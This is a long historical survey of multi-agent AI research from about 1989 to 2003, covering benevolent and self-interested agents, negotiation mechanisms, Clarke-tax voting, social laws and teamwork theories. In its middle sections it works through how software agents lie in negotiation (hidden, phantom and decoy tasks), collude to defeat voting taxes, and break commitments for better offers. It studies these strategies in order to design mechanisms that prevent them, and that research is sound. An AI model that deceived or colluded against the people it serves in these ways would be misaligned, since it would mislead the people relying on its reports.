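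This is a good reply to the charge of compliance. A vehicle-monitoring node that keeps to its own analysis may look selfish when a neighbour is waiting for help, although it is serving their shared goal. The reply is weaker against the charge about goals, because the node still has no goal beyond the network's and differs from its neighbours in what it knows or how it interprets the task. Such a node has no reason to send false information, and it will revise its conclusions when its neighbours' data show that it is wrong.

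One system in the 1989 survey relied on the benevolence assumption. Stephanie Cammarata, David McArthur and Randall Steeb studied simulated aircraft that detect a possible conflict between their flight plans and choose one aircraft to resolve it. The others send it their detailed plans, and it tries to remove the conflict by changing only its own. The best choice was usually the aircraft that had the most information about the others' plans. In very complex situations, where that aircraft had too much data to handle, it was better to choose the one with the most room to manoeuvre. The method works because no aircraft has a reason to misreport, but an airline that cared only about its own costs would want its aircraft to report that it had no room at all, since a change of course can use more fuel.

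The survey also covered cases where such motives were present, including a negotiation between two corporations' expert systems (programs that apply specialist knowledge) over the price or delivery date of a major purchase. A buyer and a seller may both want a sale, but a lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. By including such cases, Durfee and colleagues accepted that their field should deal with conflicting interests, as its critics had asked. They described techniques for reaching a compromise, such as relaxing each side's constraints step by step, but these do not by themselves stop a seller from overstating its costs.

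Durfee's 1992 survey reported a different reply. Some researchers held that shared goals were contrived and that autonomous agents had to arrive at cooperation from selfish motives. Others answered that the agents were artificial anyway, so designers could give them common goals. This reply is hard to fault for a network that belongs to one organisation, because the owner gains nothing by making the nodes selfish and then giving them incentives to help. It does not help a company whose program has to deal with a competitor's, since the company can choose only its own program's goals.

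In *On distributed artificial intelligence*, a review from the late 1980s, Castillo Hern observed that self-interest can also lead agents to cooperate, "though not always". Agents with compatible goals may even cooperate without realising it while pursuing their own ends. Designers still needed to find out how to make agents with their own goals and utility functions serve a global purpose.

### Conflict as a part of cooperation

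Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, gave conflict a positive role, whereas both sides of this dispute generally treated it as an obstacle that agents had to avoid or settle. She studied dialogue between people and computers and among artificial agents, and objected that most existing work had neglected what conflict contributes to cooperation. Her framework does not assume that agents are benevolent or sincere.

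Galliers treated conflict, cooperation and indifference as three relations between agents, each with its own pattern of beliefs and goals. Agents can recognise these relations and may be able to change them by what they say. But a speaker cannot directly give another agent a belief or goal, because each agent controls what it accepts and what it reveals. Galliers therefore set out principles for when an agent should adopt a new belief or goal, based on its existing beliefs, preferences and interests. She also defined truthfulness, lying, concealing and revealing as properties of particular acts, so an agent in her framework can be truthful in one remark and conceal something in the next, whereas the design of the early systems guaranteed that a benevolent node was honest.

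Galliers tested the framework by analysing two dialogues, the record of a real trade-union negotiation and an extract from Shakespeare's *Othello*, a play about a man whose trusted officer deceives him. The parties to a union negotiation can reach an agreement by arguing openly over their differences, and a model that assumed common goals would leave out most of what they say. The two analyses show that the theory can describe such exchanges, but not that a program could conduct one. She presented her work as a preliminary to building computer models.

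### Three ways to tell the two branches apart

By the early 1990s, the critics' concerns had become mainstream in the field. The announcement of *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi Agent Worlds* (1991), a workshop in Kaiserslautern, Germany, described "classical" DAI as mainly concerned with a common global goal and said that the field had recently been moving away from that focus. It defined an autonomous agent as one with its own goals, capabilities and knowledge, and predicted that such agents would compete as well as cooperate.

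In 1994, Durfee and Rosenschein, who came from opposite sides of the argument, tried to say what still separated distributed problem solving from multiagent systems in the original, narrower sense. Durfee had worked on the vehicle-monitoring network, and Rosenschein had helped name the benevolence assumption. They offered three views of how the two fields were related and left their colleagues to choose among them.

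On one view, a distributed problem solver is a multiagent system that meets some additional condition. Researchers had proposed three such conditions: that the agents are benevolent, have common goals, or have a central designer. Durfee and Rosenschein thought a common goal was one motive for benevolence and that a central designer would probably provide both. None of the conditions gave them a clear boundary. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, for example, dealt with labour negotiations in which both sides wanted a contract but ranked the possible contracts very differently. Whether the two sides had a common goal depends on how specific a goal has to be.

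The central-designer test has the same weakness. Suppose a legislature sets traffic rules for robots, and any robot that obeys them may enter the streets. The robots have one designer as far as the rules go, but different firms may have built them to pursue quite different goals. Durfee and Rosenschein could not say how much of an agent a common designer has to determine before the system counts as a distributed problem solver, and they expected the test's results to remain arbitrary until somebody settled this.

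An observer also cannot apply these tests just by watching what the agents do. Benevolent agents distract one another and work at cross purposes, so a failure to help does not prove that an agent is selfish. A node that ignores a request may be looking after its own interests, or it may have found more urgent work for the network. An agent that does help may be doing so because of a binding deal. To classify the system, the observer has to examine the agents' internal goals or find out who designed them and why.

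On another view, research on multiagent systems supplies the foundations for distributed problem solving. Multiagent systems researchers find the conditions in which self-interested agents deal honestly and dependably with one another, and distributed problem solving then uses these interactions to get a job done. If the aircraft in the 1989 survey belonged to rival airlines, their designers would need multiagent systems research, because the rule for choosing which aircraft should change course works only if they all report honestly.

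Durfee and Rosenschein's remaining suggestion was that the two names stand for research programmes, which may study very similar systems. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein, for example, developed a method that resembles Durfee and Lesser's partial global planning, in that agents exchange information about their local plans and adjust them. Durfee and Lesser asked how efficiently their agents coordinated and how well they coped when messages were late or nodes failed. Ephrati and Rosenschein ignored delays and failures and asked what would happen if some agents were insincere and tried to manipulate the result. Durfee and Rosenschein summarised the difference by what each programme varies and what it tries to secure:

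| Research programme | Varies | Holds fixed | Tries to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiagent systems | The agents, including their preferences | The environment | Properties within the group, such as honesty or fair access to resources |
| Distributed problem solving | The environment, including delays and failures | The agents | Performance on an outside task, such as speed and reliability |

They warned that few projects fit either row perfectly, but thought the distinction useful for choosing methods. Someone who is building a system for managing a computer network, and controls the whole implementation, can borrow from distributed problem solving. In an open system, where agents arrive without agreed ways of working together, starting from the agents' own preferences and abilities is more promising. *Working Together*, a later set of lecture slides accompanying the textbook *An Introduction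 to MultiAgent Systems*, bases the distinction on ownership. Designers who own the whole system can make its agents help whenever asked, which simplifies their work "enormously". If the agents represent different people or organisations, which the slides treat as the more general case, the designers cannot assume benevolence.

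## Rules and incentives for self-interested agents, 1989 to 1999

When agents belong to different people, nobody can give them a common goal, but their owners may still agree on rules for how the agents interact. From 1989 on, Rosenschein, by then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Gilad Zlotkin studied which rules would lead selfish agents to deal honestly and efficiently. They published a book on the subject, *Rules of Encounter*, in 1994. Economists call this kind of work mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome.

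One of their illustrations was a telephone that chooses a long-distance company for each call. Three companies' computers send it bids, and the lowest bidder carries the call. Suppose the lowest prices the companies could accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the telephone pays the winner its own bid, the first company will try to bid just below 20, and will spend money on guessing its rivals' costs. If it guesses wrong and bids 21, a more expensive company gets the call. If the telephone pays the winner the second-lowest bid, a company that cares only about profit has no reason to misstate its price, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. With honest bids, the caller pays 20 cents, 2 more than the winner would have accepted.

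Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagined company representatives meeting to choose such rules for their agents. The representatives would want agreements that waste nothing, little computation, no central decision-maker and no bias against anyone's agent. They would also want stability, meaning that no company could gain by building a more cunning agent. Because nobody can force a company to program its agent in a particular way, Zlotkin and Rosenschein tried to pair each set of rules with a strategy that no company could improve on as long as the others used it too.

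### Three kinds of encounter

They found that rules that work well in one setting may fail in another, so they sorted encounters into three classes, each more general than the one before. In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of jobs that it could do alone, and no agent can interfere with another. A cost function *c* gives a single agent's cost for doing any set of jobs. In their standard example, two agents collect letters at a post office, deliver them on foot and return. The agents can carry any number of letters, so the only cost is the distance they walk. They may walk less if they exchange letters before setting out. If they fail to agree, each delivers its own letters and is no worse off than it would be alone.

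In a state-oriented domain, an agent wants to bring the world into a certain state, and its actions can have side effects on other agents. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, gives the example of a couple with one car. If the husband drives straight to work, his wife cannot use the car. If he drops her off first, both get to work, but his trip takes longer. At the weekend, she unintentionally helps him by taking the car to a baseball game, which clears the garage for his carpentry. When no outcome satisfies both agents, they can still share the work until their goals diverge, then toss a coin to decide which one continues to its own goal.

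In a worth-oriented domain, an agent gives each outcome a value instead of counting it as a success or a failure, so it can settle for part of what it wants. For example, agents that push tiles into holes of different values can each accept fewer filled holes than they would like. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lies harder to prevent in the two more general classes of domain, and their clearest results are for the letter-delivery example.

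### How two agents divide the letters

A deal divides all the letters between the two agents. An agent's utility from a deal is the walking distance it saves, which is the distance needed to deliver its original letters minus the distance needed for the ones it ends up with. If the agents fail to agree, both get a utility of 0.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted agents to settle on the deal that maximises the product of their utilities, a solution that the mathematician John Nash had derived from a few conditions for a fair bargain. The product favours deals that benefit both sides. A deal that saves each agent 3 blocks has a product of 9, so it is preferable to one that saves them 6 and 1, which has a product of 6 but saves more in total. Agents can reach such a deal by making simultaneous offers in rounds. In each round, an agent must repeat its last offer or concede something, and if neither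 concedes, the talks end without a deal. Under the recommended strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes next.

Suppose the streets form a loop 8 blocks long. Agent 1 has a letter for a house 1 block from the post office and another for a house 3 blocks away in the other direction. Agent 2 has one letter, for the house on the far side of the loop, 4 blocks away. Each would walk 8 blocks alone, but one agent could deliver all three letters by walking the loop once. Whoever takes the letter for the far house has to walk 8 blocks and saves nothing, so the best they can do is toss a coin to decide who delivers all three letters. Each then expects to walk 4 blocks.

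### Hidden, phantom and decoy letters

This calculation requires each agent to know what the other has to deliver. If the sacks are opaque, the agents have to declare their letters, and either may lie.

Agent 1 can hide the letter for the house 1 block away. It then appears to need to walk only 6 blocks, so it could not plausibly agree to an 8-block round. The only deal that seems to benefit anyone gives both declared letters to agent 2, which walks 8 blocks, as it would have done alone. Agent 1 delivers the hidden letter itself and walks 2 blocks, instead of the average of 4 it would have walked if it had been honest.

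The lie works because there are only a few ways to divide the letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein removed this advantage with an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted coin decides which agent delivers everything. The coin is weighted so that both agents appear to save the same amount, which makes agent 1's expected walk half of *c*(all the letters) + *c*(its own) − *c*(the other's). If agent 1 hides the letter, this is half of 8 + 6 − 8, or 3 blocks, so it must walk the 8-block loop with probability 3/8. The loop passes the hidden letter's address, but with probability 5/8 agent 1 doesn't walk the loop and has to make a 2-block trip to deliver that letter. Its true expected walk is 4.25 blocks, slightly more than if it had been honest.

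An agent can also invent a letter. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two houses, one 2 blocks from the post office and the other 1 block away in the opposite direction. Each would walk 6 blocks alone. If both are honest, they take one house each and toss a coin for the nearer one, which saves each of them 3 blocks on average. Now suppose Agent 1 falsely claims to have another letter for a house 4 blocks away, beyond the nearer house. Going there would take Agent 2 8 blocks, more than it would walk alone, so it cannot be expected to take that direction. Agent 1 is given that direction instead, walks only the 2 blocks to the nearer house and back, and saves 4 blocks.

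Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a phantom letter. All-or-nothing deals make it a bad idea, because an agent that claims more work has to take on more of the joint work. Agent 1 would have to do the whole round with probability 3/4, so its actual expected walk would be 4.5 blocks, compared with 3 if it had been honest. If agent 2 lost the toss, it would ask for the letter and discover the lie.

A decoy is an invented letter that the liar can write on the spot if it has to hand one over. Suppose agent 1 would walk 6 blocks alone and agent 2 would walk 4, while one agent could deliver everything in 7. If both declare their letters honestly, an all-or-nothing deal saves each of them 1.5 blocks on average. Now suppose agent 1 also claims to have a letter for a house on its own route but off the joint one. Its own round is still 6 blocks, but the joint round appears to be 9. Under the new deal,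 agent 1 does the joint round with probability 11/18, but walks only 7 blocks when it does, because the extra letter doesn't exist. Its average saving rises to about 1.72 blocks, while agent 2's falls to 0.5.

Whether lying can pay therefore depends on both the form of the deal and the cost function. All of these examples are subadditive, meaning that doing two sets of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately. A subadditive domain is also concave if the extra cost of a new set of jobs never rises when an agent already has more to do. The decoy breaks this condition, since the invented letter adds nothing to agent 1's own round but 2 blocks to the longer joint one. In a modular domain, the cost of two sets of jobs together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of whatever they have in common. Sending faxes is modular if each connection has its own charge. Zlotkin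 and Rosenschein proved which lies can pay when two agents bargain in each kind of domain:

| Domain | Fixed division of the jobs | Coin decides who does everything | Jobs split in two, coin decides who does which part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive (letters in any town) | hidden, phantom, decoy | decoy; phantom if unpunished | hidden, decoy; phantom if unpunished |
| Concave (letters where the streets form no loops) | hidden, phantom, decoy | none | hidden |
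| Modular (faxes) | hidden | none | hidden |

The middle column contains the strongest result. In a concave domain with all-or-nothing deals, an agent never gains by lying, even if it combines all three kinds of lie, so a designer can rely on selfish agents to be honest. But the designer cannot choose the street layout, and in a town with loops, an agent can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it, as long as it knows that its own round is longer than the other agent's. It can do this even without knowing where the other agent's letters are going.

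### The Clarke tax

Bargaining works better between two agents than among many. For larger groups, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed voting with a tax that the economist Edward Clarke devised in 1971. Each agent declares what every option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. If a different option would have won without an agent's vote, that agent pays a tax equal to the margin by which that option would have beaten the actual winner.

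Suppose agent A values plan X at 10, B and C value plan Y at 4 each, and each agent values the other plan at 0. X wins 10 to 8. Without A, Y would have won 8 to 0, so A pays 8 and keeps a net benefit of 2. B and C pay nothing, because X would still have won if either had been absent.

A could not have done better by lying. Declaring any other value above 8 would have given it the same plan for the same tax, and declaring less than 8 would have lost it a net benefit of 2. If X had been worth only 6 to A, A could have made X win by claiming 10, but it would have paid 8 for a plan worth 6. B could have made Y win by claiming 7, which would have brought Y's total to 11 against X's 10. B would then have paid 6, the margin by which X would have beaten Y on C's vote alone, for a plan worth 4.

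Under the tax, an agent's net benefit is its own value for the chosen plan, plus the others' declared values for that plan, minus the highest total the others could have had without the agent. The agent cannot influence the last amount, so it does best under the plan with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' declared values. If it declares its own values honestly, the vote picks that plan. The tax thus leads a selfish agent to give the others' declared interests the same weight as its own, which is what a designer of benevolent agents would have programmed it to do.

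The tax keeps agents honest only if the money leaves the group. Suppose B and C shared A's payment equally. B could claim that Y was worth 5.8 to it. X would still win, by 10 to 9.8, but A would pay 9.8 and B would receive 4.9 instead of 4. If the money goes elsewhere, B has no reason to exaggerate, but the three agents together keep only 2 of the 10 that X is worth. Adopting Y without a tax would have given them 8 in total. In the terms of *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007), the tax is feasible, because the group needs no outside money, but not budget balanced, because the payments do not sum to zero.

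Ephrati and Rosenschein expected the total tax to fall as groups grew, since a single vote in a large group rarely changes the result. They also proposed dividing the agents into separate voting groups and having each taxed agent pay someone in another group. Agents without a common currency could pay by working towards other agents' goals later. This requires a record of debts and a way to collect them, and Ephrati and Rosenschein left open what to do about an agent that kept joining new groups to avoid paying. Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the tax. *Sequential mechanism design* (2007) has agents declare their values one after another, and in one example with three agents, the taxes come to 8, 2 or nothing depending on the order.

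Agents can also defeat the tax by colluding. If B and C each claim that Y is worth 11, Y wins by 22 to 10. Neither pays any tax, because Y would have won on the other's vote alone. B and C each get a plan worth 4 to them, and A loses a plan worth 10. The proof that honesty is best covers only agents acting separately, and Ephrati and Rosenschein listed coalitions among the problems they had not solved. In a follow-up, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, they added the drawbacks that agents have to reveal their preferences and that one agent has to count the votes.

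The vote also leaves open who will carry out the winning plan. If the agents that valued it most had to do most of the work, agents would have a reason to understate its value, even though that division might seem fair. Ephrati and Rosenschein concluded that the division of work had to be fixed beforehand, for instance as equal shares.

### Paying other agents for their work

Payment can also give one agent a reason to help another when there are only two. In the loop of streets, agent 2 passes the house 3 blocks from the post office on its way round, so it could take agent 1's letter for that house without walking any farther. Agent 1 would then walk 2 blocks instead of 8. Agent 2 gains nothing from this without payment, but any payment worth less than 6 blocks of walking would leave both agents better off.

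In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser rebuilt the Contract Net on this principle. In Smith's version, nodes bid by describing their equipment. In Sandholm and Lesser's, a self-interested contractor asks for at least what the extra task would cost it, and a manager pays at most what it would save by handing the task over. They also let either party withdraw from a contract by paying a penalty agreed in advance, so that a contractor could take a better offer.

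They thought some systems could work without prices. In their view, benevolence still suited agents within one factory, which all work for the same owner. The nodes in Lesser's vehicle-monitoring network had also worked for a single owner.

Prices do not help much if the contractor is paid but does the work badly. Sarit Kraus, another researcher on negotiation, borrowed the theory of incentive contracts from economics to address this problem. She proposed a monetary system in which agents earn rewards that they can spend later or pass on to their owners. If the employer cannot observe how hard the contractor works, the reward can depend on the result.

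For example, suppose a successful delivery is worth 20 to a manager. Careful work costs the contractor 4 and succeeds nine times in ten, while careless work costs it 1 and succeeds half the time. If the contractor gets the same fee either way, it will be careless. If the manager pays only for success, being careful gains the contractor 0.4 of the payment on average and costs it 3 more in effort, so it will be careful if the payment is at least 7.5. (At exactly 7.5 it is indifferent, and the manager can add a tiny amount to make it prefer careful work.) The manager then expects to keep 0.9 × (20 − 7.5), or 11.25. This is better than the 9 it would keep by paying 1 for careless work, but worse than the 14 it could keep if it could observe the work and pay 4 for care. The difference of 2.75 goes to the contractor, and a manager employing benevolent agents would not have to pay it.

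### Social laws

Bargaining, voting and contracting all take time while the agents are running. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed preventing many conflicts in advance, in work that first appeared in 1992 and was published in 1995 as *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a project at Stanford to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for every encounter, and if the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have little time for anything else. But if every robot kept to the right of the path, none would meet another head-on.

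A law of this kind forbids some actions so that agents can count on others not to take them. A law that is too strict defeats this purpose. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered robots that have to reach destinations on an *n*-by-*n* grid without colliding. Their first traffic law sends every robot along one snaking circuit through all the squares. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot may have to travel 99 steps to reach the square just behind it.

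Their second law assumes that robots can see the squares next to them. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original and gives priority at each junction to the robot that arrived first. Robots may turn only a few times before they leave these streets, and inside each block they must follow a prescribed route with waiting periods. A trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps then takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of *n* steps can take up to about three times as long. Over long distances the robots use hardly any extra energy. The guarantee holds only if there are few robots for the size of the grid. Within these limits, each robot can choose its destinations and their order without knowing the other robots' plans.

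In the general model, a social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which an agent may not take it. The designer picks out some states as important, such as being at each loading bay, and looks for a law under which an agent in any of these states can make a plan that is sure to reach any other important state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer actions to plan with. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a suitable law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows, and they identified conditions under which it can be solved efficiently. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer have since shown that the problem stays NP-complete for a much richer language of conditions. When several laws would work, Fitoussi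 and Tennenholtz recommend in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998) choosing the one that restricts agents least, because it leaves them the most room to adapt when their goals or abilities change.

Social laws can also require help. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention laws that require robots to return public tools to their places and to tell others where they left a tool. A robot that helps under such a law is obeying it and need not be benevolent in the voluntary sense.

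### Known values, enforced deals and law-abiding agents

These methods do not depend on good will, but they do require each agent to be able to put a number on every outcome. This is easy when only walking distance matters, and the model of the two postmen simplifies it further by giving both agents the same cost function. Saving each postman the same number of blocks is fair only if walking a block is equally burdensome to both. For the state-oriented case, Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered two cars at an intersection, where each driver can tell from the other's lane where it is going but not how much getting there matters to it. They compared a strict and a tolerant way of treating the values that agents declare. The strict one was more stable but less efficient, so a designer had to trade stability against efficiency.

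The negotiation model also assumes, as Rosenschein and Genesereth's did in 1985, that something outside the model enforces deals. Without enforcement, agent 1 could lose the toss for the 8-block round, deliver its own two letters and throw the third away. Someone must also impose the penalty for phantom letters, Clarke's tax and the payment a contractor owes for withdrawing. All of these are hard to enforce against agents that can disappear and return under another name.

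Shoham and Tennenholtz made an even stronger assumption, that all programmers obey the law. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that this suits a system with a central designer, but that an independently built agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. The objection does not apply to keeping right, because a robot that moves to the left when everyone else keeps right will only cause a collision. It applies more to the waiting periods in the second traffic law, since a robot could save time by skipping them.

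Tennenholtz (1998) later addressed this problem by studying stable social laws, which agents have no rational reason to break. Requiring stability, however, excludes some of the most beneficial laws. In the corridor with three rival delivery robots, a law that each robot must clear the first carton it finds would save everyone time, but each robot would gain by breaking it. A large enough fine would make the law stable, but the three firms would first have to agree on someone to watch the corridor and collect it.

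## Agents committed to helping teammates and users, 1990 to 2003

While some researchers disputed whether an autonomous agent should help at all, others kept designing agents to help but made that help depend on commitments. Such an agent helps only the partners it has agreed to work with, and only while the agreement lasts, so its designer needs to define exactly what the agreement obliges it to do.

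### What two drivers in a convoy owe each other

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in traffic follow the same signs and rules, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots all keep to the right, but nobody would call them a team. Drivers in a convoy act more like a single agent with its own goals.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already used the example of a two-vehicle convoy to work out the difference. A drives ahead and B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose that each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and that both know this. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the plan, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from speeding away. If B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, it has what it wanted and can pull over to enjoy the scenery, regardless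 of what A thinks.

The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may even be afraid to stop in case A misunderstands why. Both drivers mean well, but neither can rely on the other to explain its actions.

Levesque and colleagues based their remedy on a definition of individual commitment. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason for wanting *p* no longer holds. They call such an agent "fanatically" committed.

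Extending this to two agents takes more than replacing belief with mutual belief, where each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The pair would then have to keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or hopeless. But if one agent alone discovers that the goal is hopeless, that agent has to drop it at once, before any mutual belief exists. The shared goal would end too early, so by the two-agent definition they never had a joint commitment. Letting the commitment lapse as soon as mutual belief disappears would also fail, because any moment of uncertainty would end it.

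The final definition allows for private discoveries. Two agents have a joint persistent goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal.

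An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p* in the ordinary way, if it believes *p* is true and wants both agents to know it, or if it believes *p* will never be true and wants both agents to know that.

In the convoy, *p* is that A has led B until B knows the way. When B recognises its street, it believes *p* is true, so it can no longer be pursuing *p*, and it doesn't believe *p* is hopeless. The third condition still applies because A doesn't know that B has recognised the street. The only remaining case is that B wants both of them to know they have finished, and B must keep wanting this until they do. B therefore has a reason to flash its lights before it turns off. Similarly, if A realises that it cannot find B's house, it has to tell B. If A sees B stop without a signal, A isn't justified in concluding that B knows the way.

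Levesque and colleagues proved this result by assuming that an agent never changes its mind once it thinks a goal is hopeless, and that it can always tell its teammates so. Real drivers sometimes lose radio contact, so the second assumption can fail. The agents get some protection from the reason *q*, because they can use it to agree beforehand on when the commitment expires.

A joint intention is two agents' joint commitment to carry out an action while mutually believing that they are doing so. It gives each agent a reason to care about the other's part as well as its own. An agent with a joint intention will not knowingly make its partner's part impossible, and if the partner has difficulty, it will want to redo its own part so that the whole action succeeds. But it may refuse to do its part if the partner cannot do the rest, for example when lifting a piano takes both of them.

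This is benevolence in the shared-goal sense, except that the common goal comes from an agreement between the agents and ends with it. The agreement has to be sincere. If either agent suspects the other's goals, or even believes the other suspects it, they have no mutual belief and therefore no joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues acknowledged that their account gives an agent no way to detect deception. They also compared the choice to stay committed with the prisoner's dilemma, because a team falls apart if each member quits as soon as it has doubts. Commitment is therefore useful to a team, but an agent may still gain by deserting a committed partner.

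### SharedPlans and the intention that others succeed

Barbara Grosz of Harvard University and Sarit Kraus developed SharedPlans, a theory in which help follows from the intentions of individual team members. Its 1996 version distinguishes an agent's intention *to* do something from its intention *that* something happen, such as that a teammate finish its task. Tambe's 1997 article *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, which draws on both theories, explains that the second kind of intention comes with rules that lead an agent to do or say things that help its teammates.

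As Tambe summarises the theory, a group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe that each intends that the group carry out the activity, and they agree on a recipe, or set of steps. For each step, one member or subgroup must have a complete plan. The others need not know that plan, but they must believe that it exists and intend that their colleagues be able to carry out the step. This last condition gives members a reason to help with work that is not their own.

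Teams seldom have a full plan, so the theory also covers partial ones. If nobody has taken on a step, every member intends that somebody do it. A member may then volunteer, or persuade or order another member to do it. The definition of a joint persistent goal doesn't specify how a team divides its work, so two agents committed to the same goal could choose methods that cancel each other out.

The theories also differ in how an agent decides to send a message. Suppose scouts have finished surveying a battlefield while the rest of their team waits. Their joint commitment requires them to make it known that the scouting is over. Under SharedPlans, they have to infer that they should report this, because they intend the team to advance and it cannot do so until everyone knows the scouting is over. This takes more computation, but the same reasoning also leads them to report the enemy's coordinates,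 which a bare announcement would omit and which the others need to choose good positions.

### STEAM

Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California turned to these theories after his own agents failed. His group programmed simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises, and at first gave them a separate coordination plan for each situation it could foresee. As the missions grew in 1995 and 1996, the pilots failed in unforeseen ways. One company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot shot down the enemy vehicle blocking the route but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour.

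None of these pilots had a selfish motive. The commander failed in the same way as a driver who leaves the convoy without a signal. Tambe's group first responded by adding more special plans, but it could write each one only after a failure had occurred. New failures kept appearing as the missions grew, and plans written for helicopters were of little use elsewhere.

Tambe therefore wrote STEAM, short for "a Shell for TEAMwork", a set of 283 general rules about working in a team. Before a team task begins, a leader requests a commitment and the other members confirm it. The leader repeats the request if it hears nothing. Any member that later learns that the task is finished, impossible or irrelevant must tell the team. Large tasks contain smaller ones, and each step that involves several agents needs its own joint intention. The designer also specifies how a task depends on its members'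 roles. For example, if a task requires one agent to scout while the others wait for its report, and the scout crashes, the others can infer that the task has failed, and they look for a replacement.

Tambe tried the rules in two helicopter domains and in RoboCup, an international soccer competition for robots and simulated players:

| Domain | Largest team | All rules per agent | STEAM rules among them |
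|---|---|---|---|
| Attack helicopters | 8 | 1,575 | 283 |
| Transport helicopters with escorts | 16 | 1,333 | 283 |
| Simulated soccer | 11 | 454 | 110 |

The transport pilots reused every STEAM rule and needed no new rules for coordination or communication. The soccer players reused 38 percent of the rules. They were poor at judging positions and tracking one another, so they often failed to notice a teammate's failure, such as a misplaced pass, and could not then use the rules for replacing that teammate.

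In test runs of the attack missions, STEAM dealt with all nine kinds of failure that Tambe had listed from the earlier system, though it did not always save the mission. When the only scout crashed, the company still could not attack, but it returned to base, whereas under the earlier system it would have hovered indefinitely. When the orders left out the scouting role, another subteam took it over. The helicopter teams later took part in about ten exercises, and the expert pilots who set the missions judged them favourably. Tambe, Adibi and colleagues report in *ISIS* that the soccer team came third among more than thirty in its league at the 1997 competition. This result is weaker evidence for the theory because soccer results also depend on individual skills.

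STEAM does not follow the theory of joint intentions strictly, because messages take time and an enemy may overhear them. An agent weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against the likelihood and harm of poor coordination if it stays silent. Tambe compared such "balanced" teams with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that rarely did. With four attack helicopters, the balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions he tried, but the cautious team sent ten to twenty times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team sent too many messages for the simulation to run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle or left members stranded there. In one transport mission, a reckless team managed with one or two messages, but it went wrong when Tambe made the transports late for the rendezvous. A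 designer can therefore relax the requirement to inform teammates if the agents can estimate when staying silent would risk serious coordination failures.

A STEAM agent can refuse to join a task, and then no joint commitment forms. Tambe left the question of how agents should negotiate after a refusal to future work. His pilot agents had no separate interests that would give them a reason to refuse, so the experiments did not test what an agent should do when its commitment conflicts with its own interests.

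### Brownie points and the better offer

Grosz and her colleagues at Harvard studied conflicts between an agent's commitment to its team and a better offer from outside. In one of their examples, a team of people and programs maintains a computer network. One program has promised to do a routine job for the team, and then somebody offers to pay it for a private web search at the same hour. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, an agent is released from a commitment only when the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, so a better offer does not release it. In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002), Grosz, Kraus and colleagues thought that reliable agents should still be able to break a commitment occasionally.

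Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, gave each agent a private score, called brownie points, that measured how responsible it judged itself to be. The points earn the agent no money. An agent that holds a team task worth *b* and receives an offer worth *g* gains *g/b* points by refusing the offer and loses *b²/g* points by abandoning the task to accept it. If the task is worth 50 and the offer is worth 100, the agent gains 2 points by refusing or loses 25 by accepting. It loses fewer points if the task is trivial or the offer is exceptional.

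The agent then weighs its points against money. It estimates its income from accepting and from refusing, including its share of the cost to the group and what it may lose in later weeks. It divides each income estimate by the larger of the two, does the same with its two possible point scores, and combines the results using a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

Suppose an agent has 500 brownie points and receives an offer that it can accept only by breaking a promise. It estimates its total income at 1,000 if it accepts and 960 if it refuses, and its brownie points would be 475 or 502 respectively. Dividing each figure by the larger of its pair gives income values of 1 and 0.96 and brownie point values of about 0.946 and 1. If brownie points have a weight of 0.3, accepting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.946, or 0.984, and refusing is worth 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.972, so the agent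 breaks its promise. With a weight of 0.5, the values are 0.973 and 0.98, so it keeps its promise. The higher weight makes the agent more responsible, though it would still accept a good enough offer.

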